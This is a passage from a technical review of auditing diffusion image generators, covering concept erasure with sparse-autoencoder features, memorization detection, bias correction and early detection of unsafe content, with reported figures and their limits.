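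On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, PEAK reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet, a nudity detector, found from 582 to 6. It also preserved the quality of images from ordinary prompts better than most of the nine rival methods did. The features are less specific than their labels suggest. Setting three "breast" features to zero cut breast detections from 283 to 7, but also cut armpit detections from 115 to 38 and belly detections from 132 to 52.

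The evidence is mixed on whether styles are harder to erase than objects. They could be, since a style covers the whole canvas and may involve many features at many steps. In SAeUron, styles were easier to erase than objects and needed fewer features, perhaps because the benchmark's generator had been fine-tuned on 50 sharply distinct styles. On the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, PEAK erased the cartoon dog Snoopy completely but left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 13.7% of pictures. Another method reduced that to 1% but did much more damage to other styles.

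### Which steps to suppress

If objects take shape early, suppression must also start early. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) tested this by limiting its erasure to part of a 30-step run. Erasing during the first six steps was enough to remove Snoopy, but erasing only after them was unreliable. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the first six of 30 steps lower the noise level to about 5.

The cut-off depends on the concept. *SPARE* (2026) switched a prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" partway through generation and found that the colour was fixed after the first few steps. Style seems to appear later. When Cywiński and Deja tried to recognise styles from dictionary features, accuracy began to rise only around the 30th step of a longer run, later than it did for objects.

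*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) instead concentrates on the later steps, because fine-tuning a generator on the early 70% of steps badly damaged image structure, with an FID of 69.7. This conflicts with *Uni-AdaVD* less than it appears to, because fine-tuning on early steps can change the layout of every picture, whereas suppression during generation can be limited to runs in which the concept appears. The two results also measure different things, damage to the pictures in the first case and absence of the concept in the second. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) describes further schedules, including one that preserves the early steps and acts from the middle onwards.

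Cassano and colleagues applied SAEmnesia at every step on the benchmark, but only in the last 25 of 50 steps for their example pictures, to reduce artefacts. When those last steps begin, the noise level is about 1.5 and much of the layout has settled. The sampler must fill the space laid out for the removed object, and a related object is the obvious candidate. Tinaz and colleagues saw such a substitution when their mid-run edit turned a tea cup into a book. A cat detector would find no cat in a picture where a dog fills the cat's outline, and the auditor would miss that the prompt still determined an animal's pose, size and position.

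Substitution can also happen without late timing. Lu and colleagues found that two methods that alter the weights to make a concept less likely tended to produce one consistent replacement, while methods that redirect the prompt's influence produced more varied images. The replacement is worth recording in either case.

### What a detector on finished pictures can miss

A classifier may fail to find a cat because the picture has no cat or because the picture is ruined. With 20 object classes, an image that the classifier labels at random would count as a successful erasure 95% of the time. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used a vision-language model to check each picture for artefacts such as grey blobs. The unaltered generator produced them in 2% of pictures.

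They also tried using the dictionary just to locate the object. At each position where the concept's features were active, they replaced the activation with one from elsewhere in the same picture. The results for objects were as follows, in per cent.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 | 57.0 |
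| SAeUron's features, with replacement | 85.4 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia's features, with replacement | 91.4 | 91.9 | 98.0 | 15.5 |

Roughly half of the pictures from the two original methods were damaged. Their unlearning accuracy doesn't reflect this, though the score for styles reflects some of it. The artefact rates may be too low, since people who checked a smaller sample found artefacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model detected them in 40%.

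The negative multiplier is probably the cause. Feature strengths in these dictionaries are never negative in normal use, so a large negative one produces an activation that the generator has not received before. At typical settings, about 28% of the values fell outside their original distribution for both methods, and suppression succeeded on the benchmark partly because it damaged the image.

Replacement shows that the features locate objects well, although the detected positions were scattered in the early steps and clustered around the object only later. With SAeUron's features, unlearning accuracy was just 49% until the researchers widened the detected area by one position in every direction.

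The classifier can also report an object that is gone. When an automated search looked for prompts that defeat the erasure, SAEmnesia's unlearning accuracy for objects fell from 97.6% to 57.5% and SAeUron's from 83.7% to 34.2%. Cywiński and Deja had seen a similar drop, and argue that much of it is spurious because SAeUron often leaves nothing in the object's place. The classifier's output is then close to random, and the search counts a chance match as a success. In their test, the pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240.

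Nudity counts need similar care. Jiang and colleagues started from 582 detections for the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4, of which 264 were armpits, bellies and feet. *Look But Don't Touch* reports 743 for the same model and the same number of I2P images. The count also depends on the confidence cut-off for NudeNet's detections, which is 0.6 in PEAK and SAEmnesia. A lower cut-off can only raise the count. To compare a figure such as "6 detections" with another, an auditor needs the detector, the cut-off, the body parts, the prompts and the starting count.

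### Testing what remains inside

Lu and colleagues tested erasure in several independent ways, on ten objects and three styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They distinguish between methods that steer the generator away from a concept and methods that make the concept unlikely. In one test, the original generator runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the generator with the concept erased finishes the picture. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the concept for four of the methods. The final column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

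| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Search for inputs | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights, left the concept largely intact, even though all four methods look successful with ordinary prompts. The unaltered generator scored 78% on the finishing test, and UCE recovered most of that score after 10 steps. At that point the noise level is still near 5 and the unfinished picture contains little beyond broad layout, so most of the detail that made a church recognisable must have come from the erased generator's own weights.

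STEREO, which trains against inputs found by an attacker, resisted the search, but when it took over pictures after 10 steps, it recovered the concept in a fifth of them. The Task Vector method also resisted the search but could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Gradient ascent had the best results in the table, but like STEREO, it removed much of the generator's ability to draw other things.

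The finishing test lacks a comparison with a generator that has never seen a church. Such a generator might still turn a church-like layout into something a classifier accepts as a church, so the rate for perfect removal is probably above zero. Finding that rate would require training such a generator.

*TINA+* (2026) examined the activations of an image generator after concepts had been erased from it, using inputs that bring those concepts back. The activations formed separate clusters for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, although the starting noises did not. This is consistent with the concepts surviving inside the model. But the inputs were chosen because they recover the concepts, so the clusters don't show how the model responds to ordinary inputs.

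In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries only on the original generator. They use these dictionaries to compare how the original and erased generators respond to matched prompts, and to find features that respond less to the concept after erasure. They then restore part of that response in the erased generator and check whether the concept returns in new scenes. As a control, they apply the same values to randomly chosen features.

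They tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts, though not in every combination. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the concept, with the range across methods.

| Concept | Original generator | Erased, response restored | Erased, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.00–0.44 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.10–0.81 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Nudity | 0.91 | 0.48–0.77 | 0.00–0.06 |
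| Pikachu | 1.00 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Seurat's style | 0.84 | 0.55–0.94 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.68 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.00 |
| Monet's style | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Objects and nudity often returned, while most styles and copyrighted characters did not. The random control shows that not just any disturbance of this size would bring a concept back. But it can't show that the concept was still in the erased generator, because the restored response comes from the original generator and may carry the concept with it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their test as measuring whether the model still responds to the supplied direction. For each combination, they also report the better result from two ways of choosing layers, which makes the recovery rates look higher. Some of the pictures counted as recovered contain only a texture or a part of the object.

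The zeros are even harder to interpret. A failure to restore Monet applies only to the direction and strength tested, and the detector recognised Monet in fewer than half of the original generator's pictures. So the low rates for styles don't establish that styles are easier to remove.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that methods designed for these models leave a "concept residue" in FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layer for them to edit. A good result on a U-Net is therefore weak evidence that the same erasure method will work on a current transformer.

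### Checks at each stage of generation

An auditor with access to both the original and the erased generator could run the following checks. The original should fail every check except the inspection of the system itself. If it passes any other check, that check isn't sensitive enough to use on the erased generator. The intervention in the second row also needs the usual controls for size and random directions.

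| Stage | Check | What a pass would justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Find out whether the block is in the weights or in a separate component | The block applies wherever people use these weights, or only where they keep the component |
| First steps | Compare how both generators' features respond to matched prompts, then restore the weakened response | The prompt no longer produces the measured response, and restoring it at the tested strengths doesn't bring the concept back |
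| High noise, before the concept's critical window | Restart the erased generator many times from its own half-finished images | The concept rarely follows from the states this generator reaches by itself |
| Around the critical window | Let the erased generator finish images that the original began, at several noise levels | The erased generator doesn't complete the concept from the layouts tested |
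| Low noise | Save the provisional clean picture at each step and look for the concept or a substitute | The concept doesn't appear briefly and then vanish, or return late |
| Finished picture | Use people as well as detectors, try several cut-offs, and record damage and replacements | The concept appears below a stated rate for this kind of prompt |
| After release | Repeat the tests once the model has had ordinary further training | The suppression survives the kinds of training tested |

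The last check is whether the concept stays erased after later fine-tuning. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that existing methods barely address this, even though people routinely fine-tune public models.

If a model fails any of the later stages, and a generator without the concept would have passed, we can reject the claim that the concept is gone. A pass applies only to the conditions tested. In the published results for PEAK, an erased Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced six NudeNet detections on I2P at a cut-off of 0.6, and the strongest attack tested still succeeded 16% of the time. These results don't show that the model can no longer represent nudity.

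## Checking for bias, copied training images and unsafe content during generation

Auditors can check finished pictures for social bias, copied training images and unsafe content without access to the network. Examining the network's internals is worth the extra access only if it gives an earlier warning, locates the problem or offers a way to correct it.

### Social bias

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the narrow middle of the U-Nets in Stable Diffusion and P2, a face generator that takes no prompt. They trained one dictionary per generator on activations from all steps, and a small classifier to read gender, age or race from the same layer. They used the classifier's gradients to find the dictionary features that most influenced its output, then multiplied the strengths of those features by a fixed factor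 at every generation step. To balance three age groups, they picked one group at random for each batch and strengthened its features.

For gender in Stable Diffusion, the imbalance scores averaged over four occupations imply that the less common gender rose from about 10% of pictures to 47%. In P2 it rose from 34% to 50%. Race was harder to balance, and in Stable Diffusion the distance from equal shares of four groups fell only from 0.558 to 0.401, where 0 is perfect balance. Image quality held up after the gender edit, with FID improving from 120.1 to 112.8, though this may simply be because a more varied set of faces resembles the reference photographs more.

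Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck to edit, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, searched for influential layers in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. They generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, using prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. While t was between 1 and 0.7 (noise levels above about 2.3), they copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the second run into the first, then measured how far the first picture moved towards the second. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. *FAIRFLOW* learns a direction for each of these layers and adds it during the same early window.

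Their fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one group appears. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.

| Layers edited | Gender | Race | Gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Random layers | 0.430 | 0.506 | 0.398 |
| Chosen layers | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |

In FLUX.1-dev, the gender score rose from 0.084 to 0.600. With two groups, the score is twice the smaller group's share, which therefore rose from about 4% to 30%. The true balance may be better than 30%, because Chen and colleagues generated only six pictures per prompt. If they scored each occupation separately, even a perfectly balanced generator would average only 0.69.

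Reducing gender or race bias alone lowered image quality only slightly. Reducing both together in Stable Diffusion 3 lowered a learned quality score from 0.749 to 0.670. Using random layers achieved about two-thirds of the bias reduction and kept that score at 0.743, so the choice of layers matters less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. The search compared whole pictures, not only the people in them, so it may also have selected layers that control composition.

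In both methods, a person decides how often to push towards each group. The results show that the edits control gender or race, but not that the edited features or layers caused the original imbalance. Balanced counts can also leave stereotypes in place. One feature that Shi and colleagues found for gender and age corresponds to a side-on pose, which often appears in pictures of older men.

Neither study tests whether timing matters. Shi and colleagues edit every step the same way, and Chen and colleagues take their early window from previous work. Their published comparisons vary the directions, layers and strength, but not the window.

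Some imbalance can also come from the sampler. Suppose a network draws men and women equally often without a prompt, and the prompt "an engineer" would give 70% men without guidance. If guidance sharpened the odds exactly as its formula suggests, the odds of a man at guidance strength w would be (7/3)^w. That gives 84% men at w = 2 and 99.8% at w = 7.5. Real samplers follow this only roughly, but an auditor should repeat the count at several guidance strengths before attributing the imbalance to the network's features. Imbalance may also have other causes, since the unguided EDM model that Khilar studied drew some classes too often.

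### An early sign of copying

Some prompts make a generator reproduce a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a simple sign of this. At each step they measure the size of

N(prompt) − N(empty)

which is the same difference that guidance multiplies. For most prompts it is modest at the start, when both estimates are blurs. If the network has memorised one picture for the prompt, the prompted estimate resembles that picture even in pure noise, and *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) links the large early difference to this immediate reproduction.

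Wen and colleagues tested 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1 copy training images, along with 2,000 other prompts. They set the detection threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts. Using one picture per prompt and only the first step, they caught 76% of the copying prompts in 0.2 seconds. Averaging over the first ten steps raised this to 94%, and continuing to the last step brought no further gain. With four pictures per prompt, the first step alone caught 91%.

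Results from later tests of the first step vary widely. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, caught only 52% of 500 copying prompts at the same 1% false-alarm rate, and 58% at 5%. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) reports 82% at the noisiest timestep and 97% at the cleanest on Stable Diffusion 2. Differences in the ordinary prompts probably explain part of the spread. Wen and colleagues included random strings in their set, and a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on one mixture of prompts may not do so on another.

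The labels are also imperfect, because a prompt on the copying list doesn't produce a copy every time. When Joo and colleagues counted only pictures that resembled a training image, their 5% threshold caught about 55% of them, and about 87% of the pictures it flagged were copies. The 87% figure depends on the test set, where half the prompts were on the copying list.

At the first denoising step, a check for copied training images tests the prompt, so an auditor can run it over a long list of captions without generating full images. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) did this for a chest X-ray generator, where a copied image could compromise a patient's privacy. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) also needs no denoising, and reports a 5.1% improvement in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate with one generation per prompt.

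Checking at every step also increases the chance of a false alarm. If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 18 steps, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 60% of runs that copy nothing. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, solve this by recording the highest score over all steps for each run that copies nothing, then setting one threshold that only 5% of those maxima exceed. Their better version caught 99.6% of copies with 5.0% false alarms, at an average noise level of 7.7. The more cautious method of dividing the 5% among the steps gave 1.7% false alarms but didn't flag copies until the noise had fallen to 4.9.

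Those rates come from an unprompted CIFAR-10 model tested on easy cases. Jing and colleagues excluded every picture whose similarity to its nearest training image was between 0.5 and 0.9, the range where an auditor would most need help.

### Locating and correcting the copy

Often only part of a generated picture is copied from a training image, such as a product on a new background. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) finds the copied part by raising every value in one channel of the noisy latent grid by a tiny amount and measuring how much the network's estimate changes. In ordinary regions the estimate shifts too, because a slightly shifted version is about as plausible as the original, but in copied regions it barely moves, because the network returns what it has memorised. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the median ratio of output change to input change, after scaling for the noise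 schedule, was 0.88 on ordinary pictures and 0.41 inside copied regions.

The test works only at intermediate noise. For a uniform region of N pixels, Mahajan and colleagues derive a ratio of

g = Nτ² / (σ² + Nτ²)

where σ is the noise level and τ is the network's uncertainty about the region's brightness before it receives the noisy image. Copying makes τ small. With N = 100, τ = 1 for an ordinary region and τ = 0.05 for a copied one, the formula gives these ratios.

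| Noise level | Ordinary region | Copied region |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Small changes to the network's input have no effect anywhere in the picture at high noise, and pass through to the output everywhere at very low noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, step 15 of 50, at a noise level of about 3, was best for locating copies. At the last step, the map did no better than marking the whole picture as copied.

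Detecting whether an image contains any copied content worked best at step 5, where the noise level is about 7.5. This is earlier than the best step for locating the copied part. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the early detection to the prompt fixing the memorised content almost at once. In their unprompted transformer, detection worked best at step 25. The best step therefore depends on the model and on whether the goal is to detect a copy or locate it.

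On partly copied pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the marked region had an average IoU of 0.97 with the true one, compared with 0.90 for the best competing method. The detection stage is essential because plain studio backgrounds can look copied. When ordinary pictures were added to the test, the score was 0.98 with this stage and 0.62 without it.

The method isn't clearly better at detecting copying than the older signal, which is the difference between prompted and unprompted predictions. With four pictures per prompt and 1% false alarms, the new method caught 88% of copying prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 96% in 2.1, while a detector using the older signal caught 93% and 95%. Unlike the older signal, the new method also gives the location and works on generators that have no unprompted mode.

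Knowing which part of an image is copied makes it possible to correct that part with less change to the rest. Wen and colleagues suppressed copying by adjusting the prompt's embedding to shrink their signal for it. When Mahajan and colleagues confined this correction to the copied region, the copy rate fell from 20.5% to 9.0%, and the change outside the region fell from an LPIPS distance of 0.71 to 0.16.

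Other corrections change how the network uses the prompt. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (*You Don't Need All That Attention*, 2026) find prompt tokens that attract unusually strong attention, then steer away from the original prediction and towards one that relies less on those tokens. Joo and colleagues spread attention across neighbouring tokens for the first five of 50 steps and give the prompt's words more weight throughout. One setting cut average similarity to the training images from 0.54 to 0.23, but also lowered the pictures' CLIP match to the prompt from 0.301 to 0.273. When they applied a correction only to prompts that the first-step detector flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate, similarity fell only to 0.35, because the detector had missed 211 of the 500 copying prompts.

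An auditor who checks only the original captions could miss memorised images, because a model that no longer reproduces an image from its caption may still store it. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that remove the weights apparently responsible for copying. The methods cut the share of memorised images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced from 98% to 20% and 0%, respectively. Optimising the text embeddings raised those shares to 99% and 72%, but the same optimisation recovered none of the non-memorised images.

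### Unsafe content before the picture is finished

Several detectors try to stop a run before it produces nudity or violence, and they differ mainly in their inputs. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) introduced IGD, which classifies the predicted noise. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses U-Net activations from an early step. *InGuard* (2026) screens the prompt's embedding and then classifies the latent grid. *FlowGuard* (2026) converts the grid into a rough picture with a linear decoder that needs little compute, and filters out high frequencies because heavy noise hides much of the relevant content.

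*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results by step. Its detector, CSTI, subtracts one layer's unprompted activations from its prompted ones at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. For each channel, it records the mean and the typical size of the difference over all positions. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a risk score, which determines whether the run stops after step 15 or continues unchanged. Each generator and each type of content needs its own detector, trained on 144 examples of the content and 256 harmless ones. The training examples include no attack prompts, which people write to get past safeguards.

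Li and colleagues set each method's threshold so that the method wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each method caught and the time CSTI saved on the runs it stopped.

| Generator | CSTI | IGD | Wukong | Time saved by CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 71% |
| SDXL | 94.8% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 61% |
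| Z-Image | 95.8% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 62% |

Most unsafe prompts can be detected very early in denoising. Checking step 5 alone caught 88% of nudity prompts and 85% of violence prompts. Checking step 15 alone caught 92% overall, and using the three steps together caught 94.5%.

Combining steps 5, 10 and 15 reduced false alarms more than it improved detection. For this comparison, Li and colleagues set the thresholds on a separate group of harmless prompts, as a provider would have to, instead of adjusting them to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the test prompts. They aimed for a rate of at most 7.5%. The actual rates were 15.9% for step 5, 13.5% for step 10 and 10.4% for step 15, but 4.2% for all three together. The method guarantees that the rate meets the target on average when the two groups of harmless prompts are alike, so the higher rates at single steps suggest that they weren't. Real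 users' prompts would probably differ even more from those used to set the thresholds.

Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones are a harder test. After training on 200 similar prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of 1,600 such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. IGD wrongly flagged about 16% with each generator, and a text classifier wrongly flagged 38%.

It is less clear whether CSTI detects anything about the picture. Subtracting the unprompted run isolates the prompt's effect, so the detector may mostly be recognising unsafe prompts. Step 15 corresponds to a noise level of about 3.3 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but between 7 and 8 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 on its usual schedule. Detection was nearly as good in Stable Diffusion 3.5, although much less of the picture was available. The prompt-only tools in the comparison did far worse, catching at most 43% on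 average, but a fair test needs the controls described earlier for probes: a matched text-only baseline and a ranking of several pictures from one ambiguous prompt.

None of the six rival methods classifies the finished picture, so the results don't show how much accuracy a provider gives up by deciding at step 15. Li and colleagues also label an attack prompt unsafe even if the attack fails, so a classifier that correctly passed the resulting harmless picture would be marked wrong. To compare the step-15 detector fairly with a classifier of finished pictures, researchers would have to let every run finish, have people label the pictures, and score both methods against those labels at the same false-alarm rate.

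### When unsafe requests are rare

A 5% false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a test where half the prompts are unsafe can produce mostly false alarms when unsafe prompts are rare. If 1,000 of a service's million requests are unsafe, a detector that catches 94.5% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 945 unsafe requests and 49,950 safe ones.

| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 945 | 55 |
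| Harmless requests | 49,950 | 949,050 |

If one request in a thousand is unsafe, only 1.9% of the stopped requests are unsafe. The figure would be 16% if one request in a hundred were unsafe. At the original rate, half of the stops would be correct only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.1%, and 300 harmless test prompts are far too few to measure a rate that low.

The computing savings shrink as well. If each early stop saves 70% of a run, the service saves 3.6% of its total computation, but almost all of that comes from refusing harmless requests. Stopping the 945 unsafe requests saves less than 0.07% of the total.

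A provider could let the flagged runs finish and pass those pictures to a second classifier. If this classifier wrongly blocked 5% of the harmless ones, about 2,500 users would lose their pictures instead of 49,950. However, the provider would give up the saving from stopping runs early, and the 55 unsafe requests that the first detector missed would still get through. For most services, it therefore makes more sense to use early detection to choose which pictures to check again than to make the final decision.

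### Who can run these checks, and on which generators

All of these methods need the network's activations or its predictions at intermediate steps. Someone who uses a closed generator through a website or an API receives only finished pictures. They can count how often different groups of people appear, search for copied training images and classify the content, but they can't run the internal tests. The company that operates the generator can, and it could also run them for an outside auditor. If the weights are public, anyone can run the tests, but users can also remove a detector that isn't part of the weights.

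CSTI and the signal from Wen and colleagues both compare a prompted run with an unprompted one, which needs no extra computation when the sampler already performs both for guidance. FLUX.1-dev performs only the prompted run, so an auditor would have to add the other and check that the network still gives sensible output for an empty prompt.

Generators with few steps leave little time to intervene. Stopping a four-step run after the first step avoids at most three-quarters of the denoising, and stopping after the second avoids half. With a one-step generator, stopping after the only step avoids none, and Mahajan and colleagues leave extending their method to such models as an open problem.

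The evidence on copying also comes mostly from old models. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, because developers of newer models remove more duplicates from their training data. Newer models may copy less, or nobody may have found the prompts that make them copy yet.

Unlike diffusion models, autoregressive image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, so they have no noise levels at which to take these measurements. Their activations might still give an early warning, but researchers would have to determine again when each property becomes readable and the false-alarm rate at that point.
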